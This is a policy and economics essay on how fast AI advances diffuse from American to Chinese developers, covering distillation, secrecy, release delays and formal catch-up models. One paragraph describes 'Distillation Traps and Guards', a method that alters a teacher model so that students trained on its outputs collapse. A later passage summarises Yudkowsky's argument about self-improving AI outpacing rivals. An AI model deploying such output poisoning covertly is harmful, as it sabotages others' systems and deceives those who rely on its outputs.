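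The public evidence comes mostly from K3's own answers. Users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed its answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, had done the same in January, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

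This makes it likely that K3's training included text written by Claude. It doesn't show that Moonshot obtained the text directly from Anthropic, because people post Claude's answers widely online. It also doesn't show how much K3 gained from the text. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model the wrong name, and a company training on millions of useful examples could easily remove the name from them first.

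Fable 5 had probably been available for at most seven weeks when K3 came out, since GPT-5.5 Pro still led the Epoch index on 28 May and Fable 5 took the lead later. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs in the last stages of training K3, but hardly in the long first stage that a model of this size needs. It could have used outputs from older Claude models for longer.

Sceptics also point to K3's own strengths. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers cited both a lack of evidence for distillation and the model's technical innovations. K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But the leaderboard can't settle the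 question, because a model trained on another's outputs can outscore it, as one did by a clear margin on long mathematics problems in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*.

Estimates of distillation's overall importance also differ. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *America First*, a newsletter essay, cites a rough breakdown for K3 by the independent researcher Gavin Leech, but says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in it. A proper estimate would require retraining K3 without the American outputs, which only Moonshot could do.

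### Whether followers depend on released models

*America First* argues that if Chinese developers advance by copying public American models, as American accusers claim, then slower American releases would slow them too, and China would not simply overtake the United States. The essay calls this speculation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument and expects that if the American frontier halted, China would need longer to catch up than its present lag suggests.

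How strong this reliance is depends on whether distillation only saves followers compute and time or limits what they can do. If it only saves compute and time, a follower without a teacher model needs more of both, but it can keep advancing and eventually lead. If followers can do no better than their teachers, they will stop close to the leader's last released model.

Kimi K2.6, which matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute, allows a rough estimate of the discount. General progress in methods leaves a factor of about five unexplained if methods improve threefold a year, and about 2.3 if they improve tenfold. Suppose that distillation accounts for all of the remainder, and call that factor m. The earlier formula for the lag becomes

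lag = (ln R + g·d − ln m) / (c + g)

With compute growing fivefold a year, losing distillation would then add about seven months to the lag in the first case and two and a half months in the second. Both figures are probably too high, because Moonshot's own methods, its scores on familiar tests and errors in the estimate for GPT-5 must account for some of the difference. The higher figure is still consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double if they could learn nothing from the leader.

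Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a higher figure, an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies acted against both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips, but it does not separate the effects of the two. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, so even by the American government's account, Moonshot had help from abroad besides distillation.

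There is weaker evidence that distillation prevents a model from surpassing its teacher. No Chinese model has led the Epoch index since 2023, but a shortage of chips would also explain this. Student models sometimes outscore their teachers, and developers can continue training them with reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek had published GRPO before o1 existed, and American developers now use methods that originated in China. Even *2028* credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class, innovative talent". The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers, however, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

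If followers learn mainly from models they can query, they should be furthest behind on skills that are strongest in models leaders keep from the public. Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, allows a partial test because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in April 2026. K3 trailed by more on cyber tests than its general score would suggest, but it is only one model, and Moonshot may not have worked on those skills. Raman and colleagues found that a stronger rival does not predict a stronger next model. This is evidence against the idea that followers learn mainly from rivals' models, although the data cover developers in general.

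Leaders can also try to make released models less useful as teachers for rival models. American agencies recommend varying the answers given to suspected distillers or limiting the depth of reasoning in those answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a stronger method, which adjusts a teacher so that it still scores well but students trained on its outputs do very badly. One adjusted teacher scored 53% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, while its student scored 2%, well below what guessing would achieve. The experiments used only small open models. A rival that saw such poor results would also discard the data and look for another teacher. A single company can therefore protect its own model, but followers lose access to good teachers only if all the leading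 developers do the same.

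## What keeps some advances from spreading

If a developer stops rivals from training on its model's outputs, they can still learn its methods from papers, conversations or departing staff. Leading companies have tried to prevent this too, mostly by publishing less. Other obstacles, such as the time it takes to train a model, would slow rivals even if the leading companies published everything.

### How much companies have stopped publishing

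OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the training compute and how the company built the dataset. For later models it has relied on launch posts, model pages and safety documents, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026). Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who joined Anthropic, explains that the company publishes its work on safety but not how it trains its best models. Google DeepMind's stricter review covers methods and has also held back papers that showed weaknesses in Google's or OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

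*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. The average fell partly because the 2025 edition used different questions and added secretive companies such as xAI.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied the same 24 criteria to 41 releases of open models to measure disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage of training. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights included the training code or enough detail to reconstruct the data.

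If better data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency, as Epoch AI has argued, developers are withholding their most valuable advances. But the audit leaves out reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek described in some detail in its R1 paper, so it understates how much followers can learn from published work.

Publishing less seems to have given companies only a small advantage in knowledge. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for Redwood Research, Buck estimates that a well-connected outsider would learn about as much from joining a leading company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff at AI companies gave him similar estimates. But he was rating information that helps with safety research, and someone building a rival model might gain more.

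Rivals already knew some of what AI companies kept secret. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about DeepMind's improved rule for dividing compute between model size and data before DeepMind published it. The main exception is reasoning models, which OpenAI kept secret for about ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach.

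### Protecting methods from theft and leaks

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a method is harder to contain because it exists in code, messages, slides and people's memories. Valuable methods can be simple. The central idea of the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call, while a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

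Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways a rival could obtain a method. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much in conversation or at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless call the problem "not intractable", and they define five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers.

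| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Encryption, staff training, sharing research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most state operations (about 100 people, a year and $10 million) | Shielded rooms, travel limits, two-person access to sensitive methods | Large |
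| 5 | Top-priority state operations (about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion) | Isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

The higher levels work partly by keeping researchers ignorant of one another's work. In an example from the RAND report, a researcher who selects training data wants to know how a training method behaves with different data. At level 3, she gets only a summary from which a colleague has removed the method. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on it. Improving a model often requires combining this kind of knowledge, so stronger secrecy is likely to slow the company's own progress.

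It is fair to call the first three levels "not intractable." The top two may require government help and years of preparation, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the cost. Nobody has measured how many months of secrecy any level would add.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks to China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that thousands of people at the leading companies could see the most important secrets with almost no background checks. He meant methods still in development, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. He expected these secrets to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more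 computing power.

The forecast's two years ended in June 2026 without public proof of such a leak. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, two years before the forecast, and the files were about computing clusters. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned details of how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The hacker also acted before the forecast and had no known ties to a foreign government. But a successful spy would try to leave no public trace, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

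The gap between American and Chinese developers is an indirect test of whether AI companies have kept their methods secret. Aschenbrenner expected a few American companies to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets, and he thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The best Chinese developers are still only about eight months behind, which by his reasoning suggests that the secrets leaked. But Chinese developers could also have kept up by finding the methods themselves or training on American models' outputs, and there is evidence of both.

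Reinforcement learning for reasoning is probably the most important breakthrough of the kind he had in mind. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, four months before the forecast, so it didn't need to steal OpenAI's method, though it may have had other help.

Some of the security measures in the RAND report could provide better evidence. In a canary trap, a company gives each recipient of a document a slightly different version or plants false details in it. If one of those details turned up in a Chinese company's code, it would show that the document had leaked and might identify the source. American companies could also search Chinese open-weight models for an arbitrary design choice that they had never disclosed and that an independent team would be unlikely to make. This search would miss many leaks, because weights reveal a network's design but little about how the developer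 trained it.

Aschenbrenner was right to worry that China would stay close, but it isn't clear that leaks were the reason. "Key breakthroughs" is also too vague for anyone to score the forecast properly.

He thought companies could keep secrets if they tried. He had heard that an employee of a quantitative trading firm could reveal enough in an hour to destroy the firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their advantages. The comparison is imperfect because a trading firm doesn't sell a product that shows customers what its methods can do.

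### Know-how and the ability to use it

An hour's conversation would be enough for a rival trading firm to pick up an advance because it already has the staff and systems to use what it hears. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) summarises Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1990 theory of absorptive capacity, which argues that an organisation's ability to use new knowledge depends on the related knowledge it already has. It also cites Gabriel Szulanski's finding that knowledge can be hard to move even within one company, because the recipient may lack the background to use it or nobody may know exactly why a practice works.

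When a large training run succeeds, its engineers may not know which of their many decisions mattered. A team copying the run with different chips and data has to change some of those decisions and can't tell which changes are safe.

*Hivemind* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Hansen, which found that weak ties between people help them discover who has useful knowledge but hinder the transfer of complex tacit knowledge. That would help explain why gossip between AI companies tends to reveal a project's direction but not a working method.

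Absorptive capacity, a company's ability to use outside knowledge, also limits how much research a follower can avoid. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If followers could just copy finished training recipes, they would need far fewer experiments.

Several well-funded developers have done badly despite having access to everything their rivals published. Meta's Llama 4 was about half a year behind the frontier, although it came out more than two months after DeepSeek's R1 paper. xAI's Grok 4 needed about five times as much compute as GPT-5 for similar performance. In August, Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout at Google DeepMind, even though Google had invented the Transformer.

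These cases show that money, chips and public methods aren't enough, but none of them separates the effect of tacit knowledge from other causes. Meta had little time to use the R1 paper before it released Llama 4. xAI may have accepted some waste to move quickly. Google has plenty of know-how and led the Epoch index as recently as March 2026, so its problems more likely come from poor organisation or the loss of staff. Meta is the best example of a lack of know-how slowing a company down. It had closed most of its gap a year later, after an expensive hiring campaign, which suggests that it had lacked something the right hires could provide.

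AI tools may reduce this obstacle. In a personal blog post, dhavala (2026) argues that scientific ideas spread quickly while engineering experience stays with the teams that built it up, but takes seriously the objection that coding agents now do much of the engineering. A follower could use such an agent instead of hiring an experienced engineer. However, the best agents run on the leaders' own models, and the leaders decide when to sell access.

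### Time, experiments and data

A follower with complete instructions and skilled staff still has to train its model. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run, so a follower that learned everything on release day would need at least three months to match the new model. That accounts for most of the four-month lag on familiar tests and leaves one month for preparation. Followers that match a new model this quickly probably started early or added training to an existing base model, as DeepSeek did for R1.

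Developers need compute to test which methods work for them, especially when a method helps only at large scale. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Reinforcement learning requires practice tasks and the systems to run them. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across a wide range of tasks, because a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error. Followers can buy some practice tasks, but not all the data a leader collects from its own work. According to AI Frontiers, for example, Google trained a coding assistant on proprietary data and lets only its own engineers use the assistant. A rival that learned the training method would still lack the data.

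Some engineering is useful only on particular hardware. FlashAttention, one of the methods Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, is a published technique that makes a model faster by reducing how often the chip reads and writes memory. The principle is general, but the code has to suit the chip. A Chinese developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to redo much of this work. Ding's files would also have been of limited use to a company without Google's chips.

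### Models that companies keep to themselves

A developer can't train on the outputs of a rival's model until it has access to that model. AI Frontiers reports that companies keep leading models in-house for months before release. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but planned to hold it back for months.

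Companies can also use these models to improve their own research. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The company reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average, but outsiders can't check this figure. In April 2026, the company gave only selected partners access to the model.

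Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally, according to Buck. Rivals could not train on the model's answers, but they learned what it could do. That knowledge alone can save a well-equipped rival months. A company that wants to slow its strongest rivals would therefore have to hide its results as well as its model.

Withheld models also make measured lags too short, because lags are counted from public release. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months apart, but OpenAI had been working on reasoning models for much longer and had an early system called Q* by November 2023.

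| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Has Q* internally | |
| February 2024 | | Publishes GRPO |
| 12 September 2024 | Releases o1-preview | |
| 20 November 2024 | | Previews its reasoning model |
| 20 December 2024 | Announces o3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | | Releases R1 |
| 16 April 2025 | Releases o3 | |

R1 came out about 14 months after the earliest date in the table. This overstates DeepSeek's lag, because Q* was probably much less capable than o1. Comparing only released models puts DeepSeek four months behind OpenAI in January 2025, but this understates the lag because it leaves out o3, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier but not yet released.

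To estimate the lag between building two equally capable models, one has to adjust for the time each company waits before release:

lag in building = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

Suppose a follower releases its model four months after the leader does, and the leader waited three months to release its finished model while the follower waited one. The follower then built its model six months after the leader. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, although it spent part of that time on further training and testing. If the leader in the example had waited seven months, the follower would have been ten months behind in building.

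Buck thinks competition now makes companies release models fairly quickly. A correction of one to three months for the delay before release therefore seems reasonable for most models in 2026, with more for exceptions such as Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but the index would not include a better model that its developer has not disclosed.

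The law gives outsiders little help in checking. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report how these models compare with public ones and how much compute they use. They acknowledge that such details could reveal a new training run to competitors, so they propose giving the most sensitive ones only to regulators and auditors.

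### Which brakes a company can tighten

Companies can slow the spread of an advance through their choices about what to publish, how well to protect what they don't publish and when to release a model. Whatever they choose, a follower still needs skill, chips and training time, and governments can make chips harder to get. These needs mostly delay followers, and a well-prepared follower can shorten the delay by starting early.

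Companies can also slow the spread of advances through employment contracts, at least outside California. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). A year is longer than the best followers take to catch up, so a researcher's knowledge of specific methods may be largely out of date by the time they join a rival. Critics warn that the clauses may push researchers abroad.

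When secrecy delays the spread of methods, the lag grows by less than the delay. By the earlier formula, six extra months of delay add about two and a half to three and a half months to the lag.

Secrecy also slows the leader's own research. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should accept research at 90% of its normal speed if this stops its methods from leaking. Suppose secrecy puts a follower 12 months behind in methods instead of six, but the follower then does its own research at the leader's old speed. The leader loses 1.2 months of progress each year, so the extra six months are gone after five years. But if the follower depends on the leader's methods, it slows down too, and the leader keeps its advantage. Strict secrecy therefore works better against a follower that mostly copies than against one that can develop its own methods.

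A single company's secrecy is also of limited use if its rivals know the same method. If three companies know it and each has an independent 20% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If one of them cut its own risk to zero, the chance would still be 36%.

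## How long a lead lasts when the leader stops or slows

A follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as it gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower slows as it closes the gap and may need much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of this effect to estimate how long one country could pause AI development before another overtook it.

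### A follower with two sources of progress

In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, called a. Diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, called δ. If the gap is G, then

follower's speed = a + δ × G

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed, quickly at first and then more slowly. The follower catches up after

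T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower gets four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G / (a + δG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

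The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, and it rises the more the follower depends on diffusion. The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion can therefore be calculated from the lag and the catch-up time. For example, a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion's share is u / (1 + u), or about 80%. The table repeats Gan's calculation for three lags and adds the implied value of δ for each.

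| Lag | Catch-up time | Ratio | u | Progress from diffusion | Share of the gap closed each month (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

Suppose both countries advance 14 points a year on the Epoch index, with the follower six months, or 7 points, behind. In the middle row, the follower gets about 2.8 of its 14 points a year from its own research and 11.2 from diffusion. After the leader stops, the follower closes 4.8 of the 7 points in the first six months but takes another six months to close the last 2.2.

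### A leader that keeps moving

If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles where the follower moves just as fast. Gan shows that this happens at a gap of (v − a) / δ. The paper does not give the corresponding lag, but dividing the gap by the leader's speed produces it:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

The lag can never settle above 1/δ, however fast the leader moves. In the six-month example, a is about 0.2v and δ is 0.133, so the formula gives a lag of six months. Gan also fits a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as compute grows and as AI takes over more of the work. In that version, δ is lower, at 0.106. If a is still 0.2v, the lag is about 7.5 months and its upper limit is 9.4 months.

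The next table keeps δ at 0.133 and the follower's own research at 2.8 points a year, and changes only the leader's speed.

| Leader's speed (points a year) | Gap after it settles | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.6 points | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 14 | 7 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 28 | 15.8 points | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| 56 | 33 points | 7.1 months | 22 months |

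A constant lag does not show that the follower could advance without the leader. A follower that did no research would also settle into a constant lag, of 1/δ, and would then advance as fast as the leader until the leader stopped.

The lag is also a poor measure of the capability gap when the leader speeds up. If the leader goes from gaining 14 points a year to gaining 56, the lag grows by about a month, but the gap nearly quintuples.

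In this model, slowing down is safer for the leader than stopping, but it still shrinks its lead. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. A leader that slows to half its former speed stays ahead, but if it later stopped, its lead would last less than seven months instead of 12.

### Where the twelve months come from

The lag and catch-up time in Gan's example come from AI Futures Project, which in August 2026 put the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It published both estimates, without calculations, in a set of policy proposals that took "the better part of a week" to write.

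The lag is better supported than the catch-up time because it agrees with the benchmark evidence. The catch-up time is a judgement about something that has never happened, and the result is sensitive to it. With a six-month lag, diffusion's share would be 58% if catching up took nine months and 94% if it took 18.

The 80% figure is also not independent evidence that China depends on American work. AI Futures Project chose a catch-up time longer than the lag because it already believed that much of China's progress came from distillation and American algorithms, and Gan's formula converts that belief into a percentage. Gan acknowledges this, calling the share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

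ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. This is a lag, not a catch-up time, though it looks similar to one. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower that could learn nothing would fall further behind every month, so its lag would never stabilize.

Comparing each side's compute gives a rough check on the 12-month estimate. In Gan's fuller version, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed. To match the estimate, the follower's own research has to run at just 13% of the leader's pace, which takes 1.7% of the leader's compute. Chinese developers seem to have more than that. The estimates for OpenAI and DeepSeek imply that DeepSeek has between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Chan's investment figures also suggest a share above 1.7%. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion in three years,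 or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

With a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute, the follower's own research would run at 32–45% of the leader's pace. Gan calculates how long followers of about this strength would take to catch up from six months behind. A follower at 27% of the leader's pace would need 9.1 months, and one at 42% would need 7.6, so China would catch a halted leader in roughly seven and a half to eight and a half months. This estimate could be too low if Chinese researchers get less out of each chip, for example because they have less experience with large training runs. But catching up would take 12 months only if the follower were much weaker than China appears to be from the evidence on chips.

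### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats δ as constant, but the record suggests it isn't. With δ at 0.106, the lag should settle at no more than 9.4 months, but in May 2024 Chinese developers were 14 months behind. Either diffusion was slower then, or they had started from further back and were still catching up. In both cases, a δ fitted to one pair of estimates is a poor guide to the lag over several years.

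A halt could itself change δ. Followers would have longer to study the leader's best model and collect its outputs if the leader kept selling access to it, but they would have less to learn from if the leader withdrew it.

The assumption that diffusion is proportional to the gap matters even more, because it makes the last stretch of catching up so slow. Alternatively, each method might reach the follower after a fixed delay, however large the gap. If each year compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, a follower with half the leader's compute that gets each method six months late is 5.5 months behind. If the leader halts, its existing methods keep reaching the follower for another six months, so the follower catches up in 5.5 months without slowing down.

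With a fifth of the leader's compute, the same follower lags by 9.6 months and catches up 12 months after the leader halts, assuming the follower finds no new methods itself. The catch-up time is only 1.25 times the lag. With a fixed delay, a one-sided halt therefore leaves much less time before the follower catches up than it does in Gan's model.

Followers probably catch up in two ways. Methods reach them after a delay, and they also gain in proportion to how far behind they are. DeepSeek's imitation of o1 looks like the first, since the value of the idea did not depend on how far behind DeepSeek was. Distillation fits the second better, because a model can learn more from a much stronger teacher.

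The regression by Raman and colleagues on LM Arena ratings is some evidence against the proportional version. If diffusion closed 13% of the gap each month and developers released a model every three months, the rival's rating should have a weight of about a third in predicting a developer's next rating. Raman and colleagues found a weight close to zero. However, their test would miss a follower that learned from the leader in every category at once.

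Another problem is that Gan measures capability on a single scale, while the size of a lead depends on the task. Chinese models trail by about four months on familiar tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar tasks, so a halted leader might lose first place on public benchmarks while still clearly ahead on unfamiliar tasks. The scale also starts beyond today's models, with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Using its δ for 2026 therefore means extrapolating backwards from hypothetical future systems.

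The basic model also leaves out secrecy, which would lower δ. Gan finds that halving δ at the time of the halt lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Secrecy helps far more if it begins years earlier, because the gap then has time to grow. In the steady-state formula, halving δ doubles the lag from six months to 12 and the catch-up time from 12 months to 24.

### Would a one-sided slowdown lose the lead?

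The simplest view is that China would continue at its present speed and overtake the United States. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down would hurt the United States both in the race to superintelligence and in open-weight models. His main evidence is that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

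Download counts measure adoption, so they are weak evidence of which country can build the best model. Leavy's worry could still be justified, because a country might lose customers even while it keeps its technical lead. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue in a slowdown but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

Those who expect China to slow down if the United States does mostly argue that weaker American models would leave Chinese companies less to copy. This fits the strategy of "fast follow" that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes to China, which accepts a gap of one or two years in AI models while the country spends a decade catching up in chips. AI Futures Project, which expects China to slow down, adds that China might choose to do so for its own safety, and that the United States could speed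 up again if it was about to lose the lead.

AI Futures Project used to put more weight on compute. In an earlier essay, it argued that algorithmic secrets leak so easily between America and China that neither can get far ahead in methods, and that America leads because it has more chips. If so, an American halt would give China time to accumulate the chips it lacks, and the loss of American algorithms would matter less.

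ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. If the government limited companies' compute or their use of AI in research, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute would slow progress less than one might expect. If companies kept developing models but waited longer to release them, China would have less to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink at all. For example, if following closely gains Chinese developers six months of progress, holding back each American model for six more months would remove about that much.

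Dario Amodei stands between the two camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He has called China's possible refusal to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. He also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" through chip controls and limits on distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

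In Gan's simple model, a leader that takes two years to make one year's progress ends 2.8 points ahead instead of 7. If it takes three years, it ends 1.2 points ahead, which is too little to measure reliably. Both results assume that the follower's own research never speeds up. If that research doubled in speed every year, a leader moving at half speed would lose its lead after about 23 months.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a stronger slowdown, requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. In his fuller version, Gan assumes that a company at full speed spends 50% on this. He finds that a leader at 5% keeps its lead, but its catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. The leader stays ahead until its share drops below about 0.85%, by which point it has no time left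 to respond.

Being overtaken might not be permanent either. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits three years and loses first place, but after restarting it still reaches the end of the scale first. This happens because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. The result depends on the same assumption of a weak follower, which the evidence on chips calls into question.

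China shows little sign of slowing down voluntarily. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and *China Daily* described the proposal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". However, Chinese standards officials also warn that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. *China Daily* also favoured cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

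An agreement would let both countries pause without either falling behind, but the leader would still need time to react if the follower cheated. Gan finds that the time available shrinks during the pause, because the follower keeps adding chips while its models stay the same. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after one year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. An agreement that freezes models but not chips therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

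Much of the disagreement about one-sided slowdowns comes from treating a short pause, a long halt and a lower speed as the same policy. The United States could probably stop for a few months and stay ahead. It would probably lose its lead if it stopped completely for more than a year, since even AI Futures Project expects China to catch up in about that time, and the evidence on chips suggests it could happen sooner. The effect of a moderate slowdown is the hardest to judge because it depends on how fast China's own research would go, which nobody outside its laboratories has measured.

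### Why the pauses of 2026 do not settle it

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, for weeks rather than months. By November they had new models at the top of the Epoch index. A pause by one company also doesn't stop progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from any rival that is still advancing.

Even a complete American halt of that length would have revealed very little. The table shows how much of the gap would be closed by a self-sufficient follower and by one that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. Both start 7 points behind and are moving at 14 points a year.

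| Length of halt | Self-sufficient follower | Follower that relies on diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | Under 0.1 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |

A single model's score is often uncertain by several points, so an observer would need a halt of at least six months to tell these followers apart, and by then the self-sufficient one would have caught up. Long release delays would be a less drastic test. If American companies held back their best models for six months and Chinese progress slowed soon after, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers depend on access to those models.

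## Whether leads shrink or compound

In Gan's model, a follower learns faster the further behind it is, so diffusion tends to shrink leads. But being ahead may make a leader faster, for example because it has the best AI to do research with. If that effect is stronger than diffusion, a small lead grows by itself, and AI is not structurally diffusive.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. Hanson thought it very unlikely. He expected progress in AI to come from many small innovations, as it does in the rest of the economy, and he thought most of these would leak or be for sale. A project that used everyone's innovations would do better than one that relied on its own, so he expected the leaders to stay fairly close together.

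Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would break this pattern. Human inventors had improved their tools for centuries but not their own brains, whereas an AI could use each improvement to itself to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average and grows exponentially if it triggers slightly more than one. He thought one project could cross a similar threshold and leave close rivals far behind. He also doubted that projects with different designs could use much of each other's work.

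The evidence so far favours Hanson on leaks. Developers use similar network designs, and methods such as GRPO and rotary position embeddings have spread between competing companies. But Yudkowsky's main argument was about AI that does most of its own research, and no developer is known to have that yet. Hanson's view could hold while people do the research but fail once AI does most of it.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

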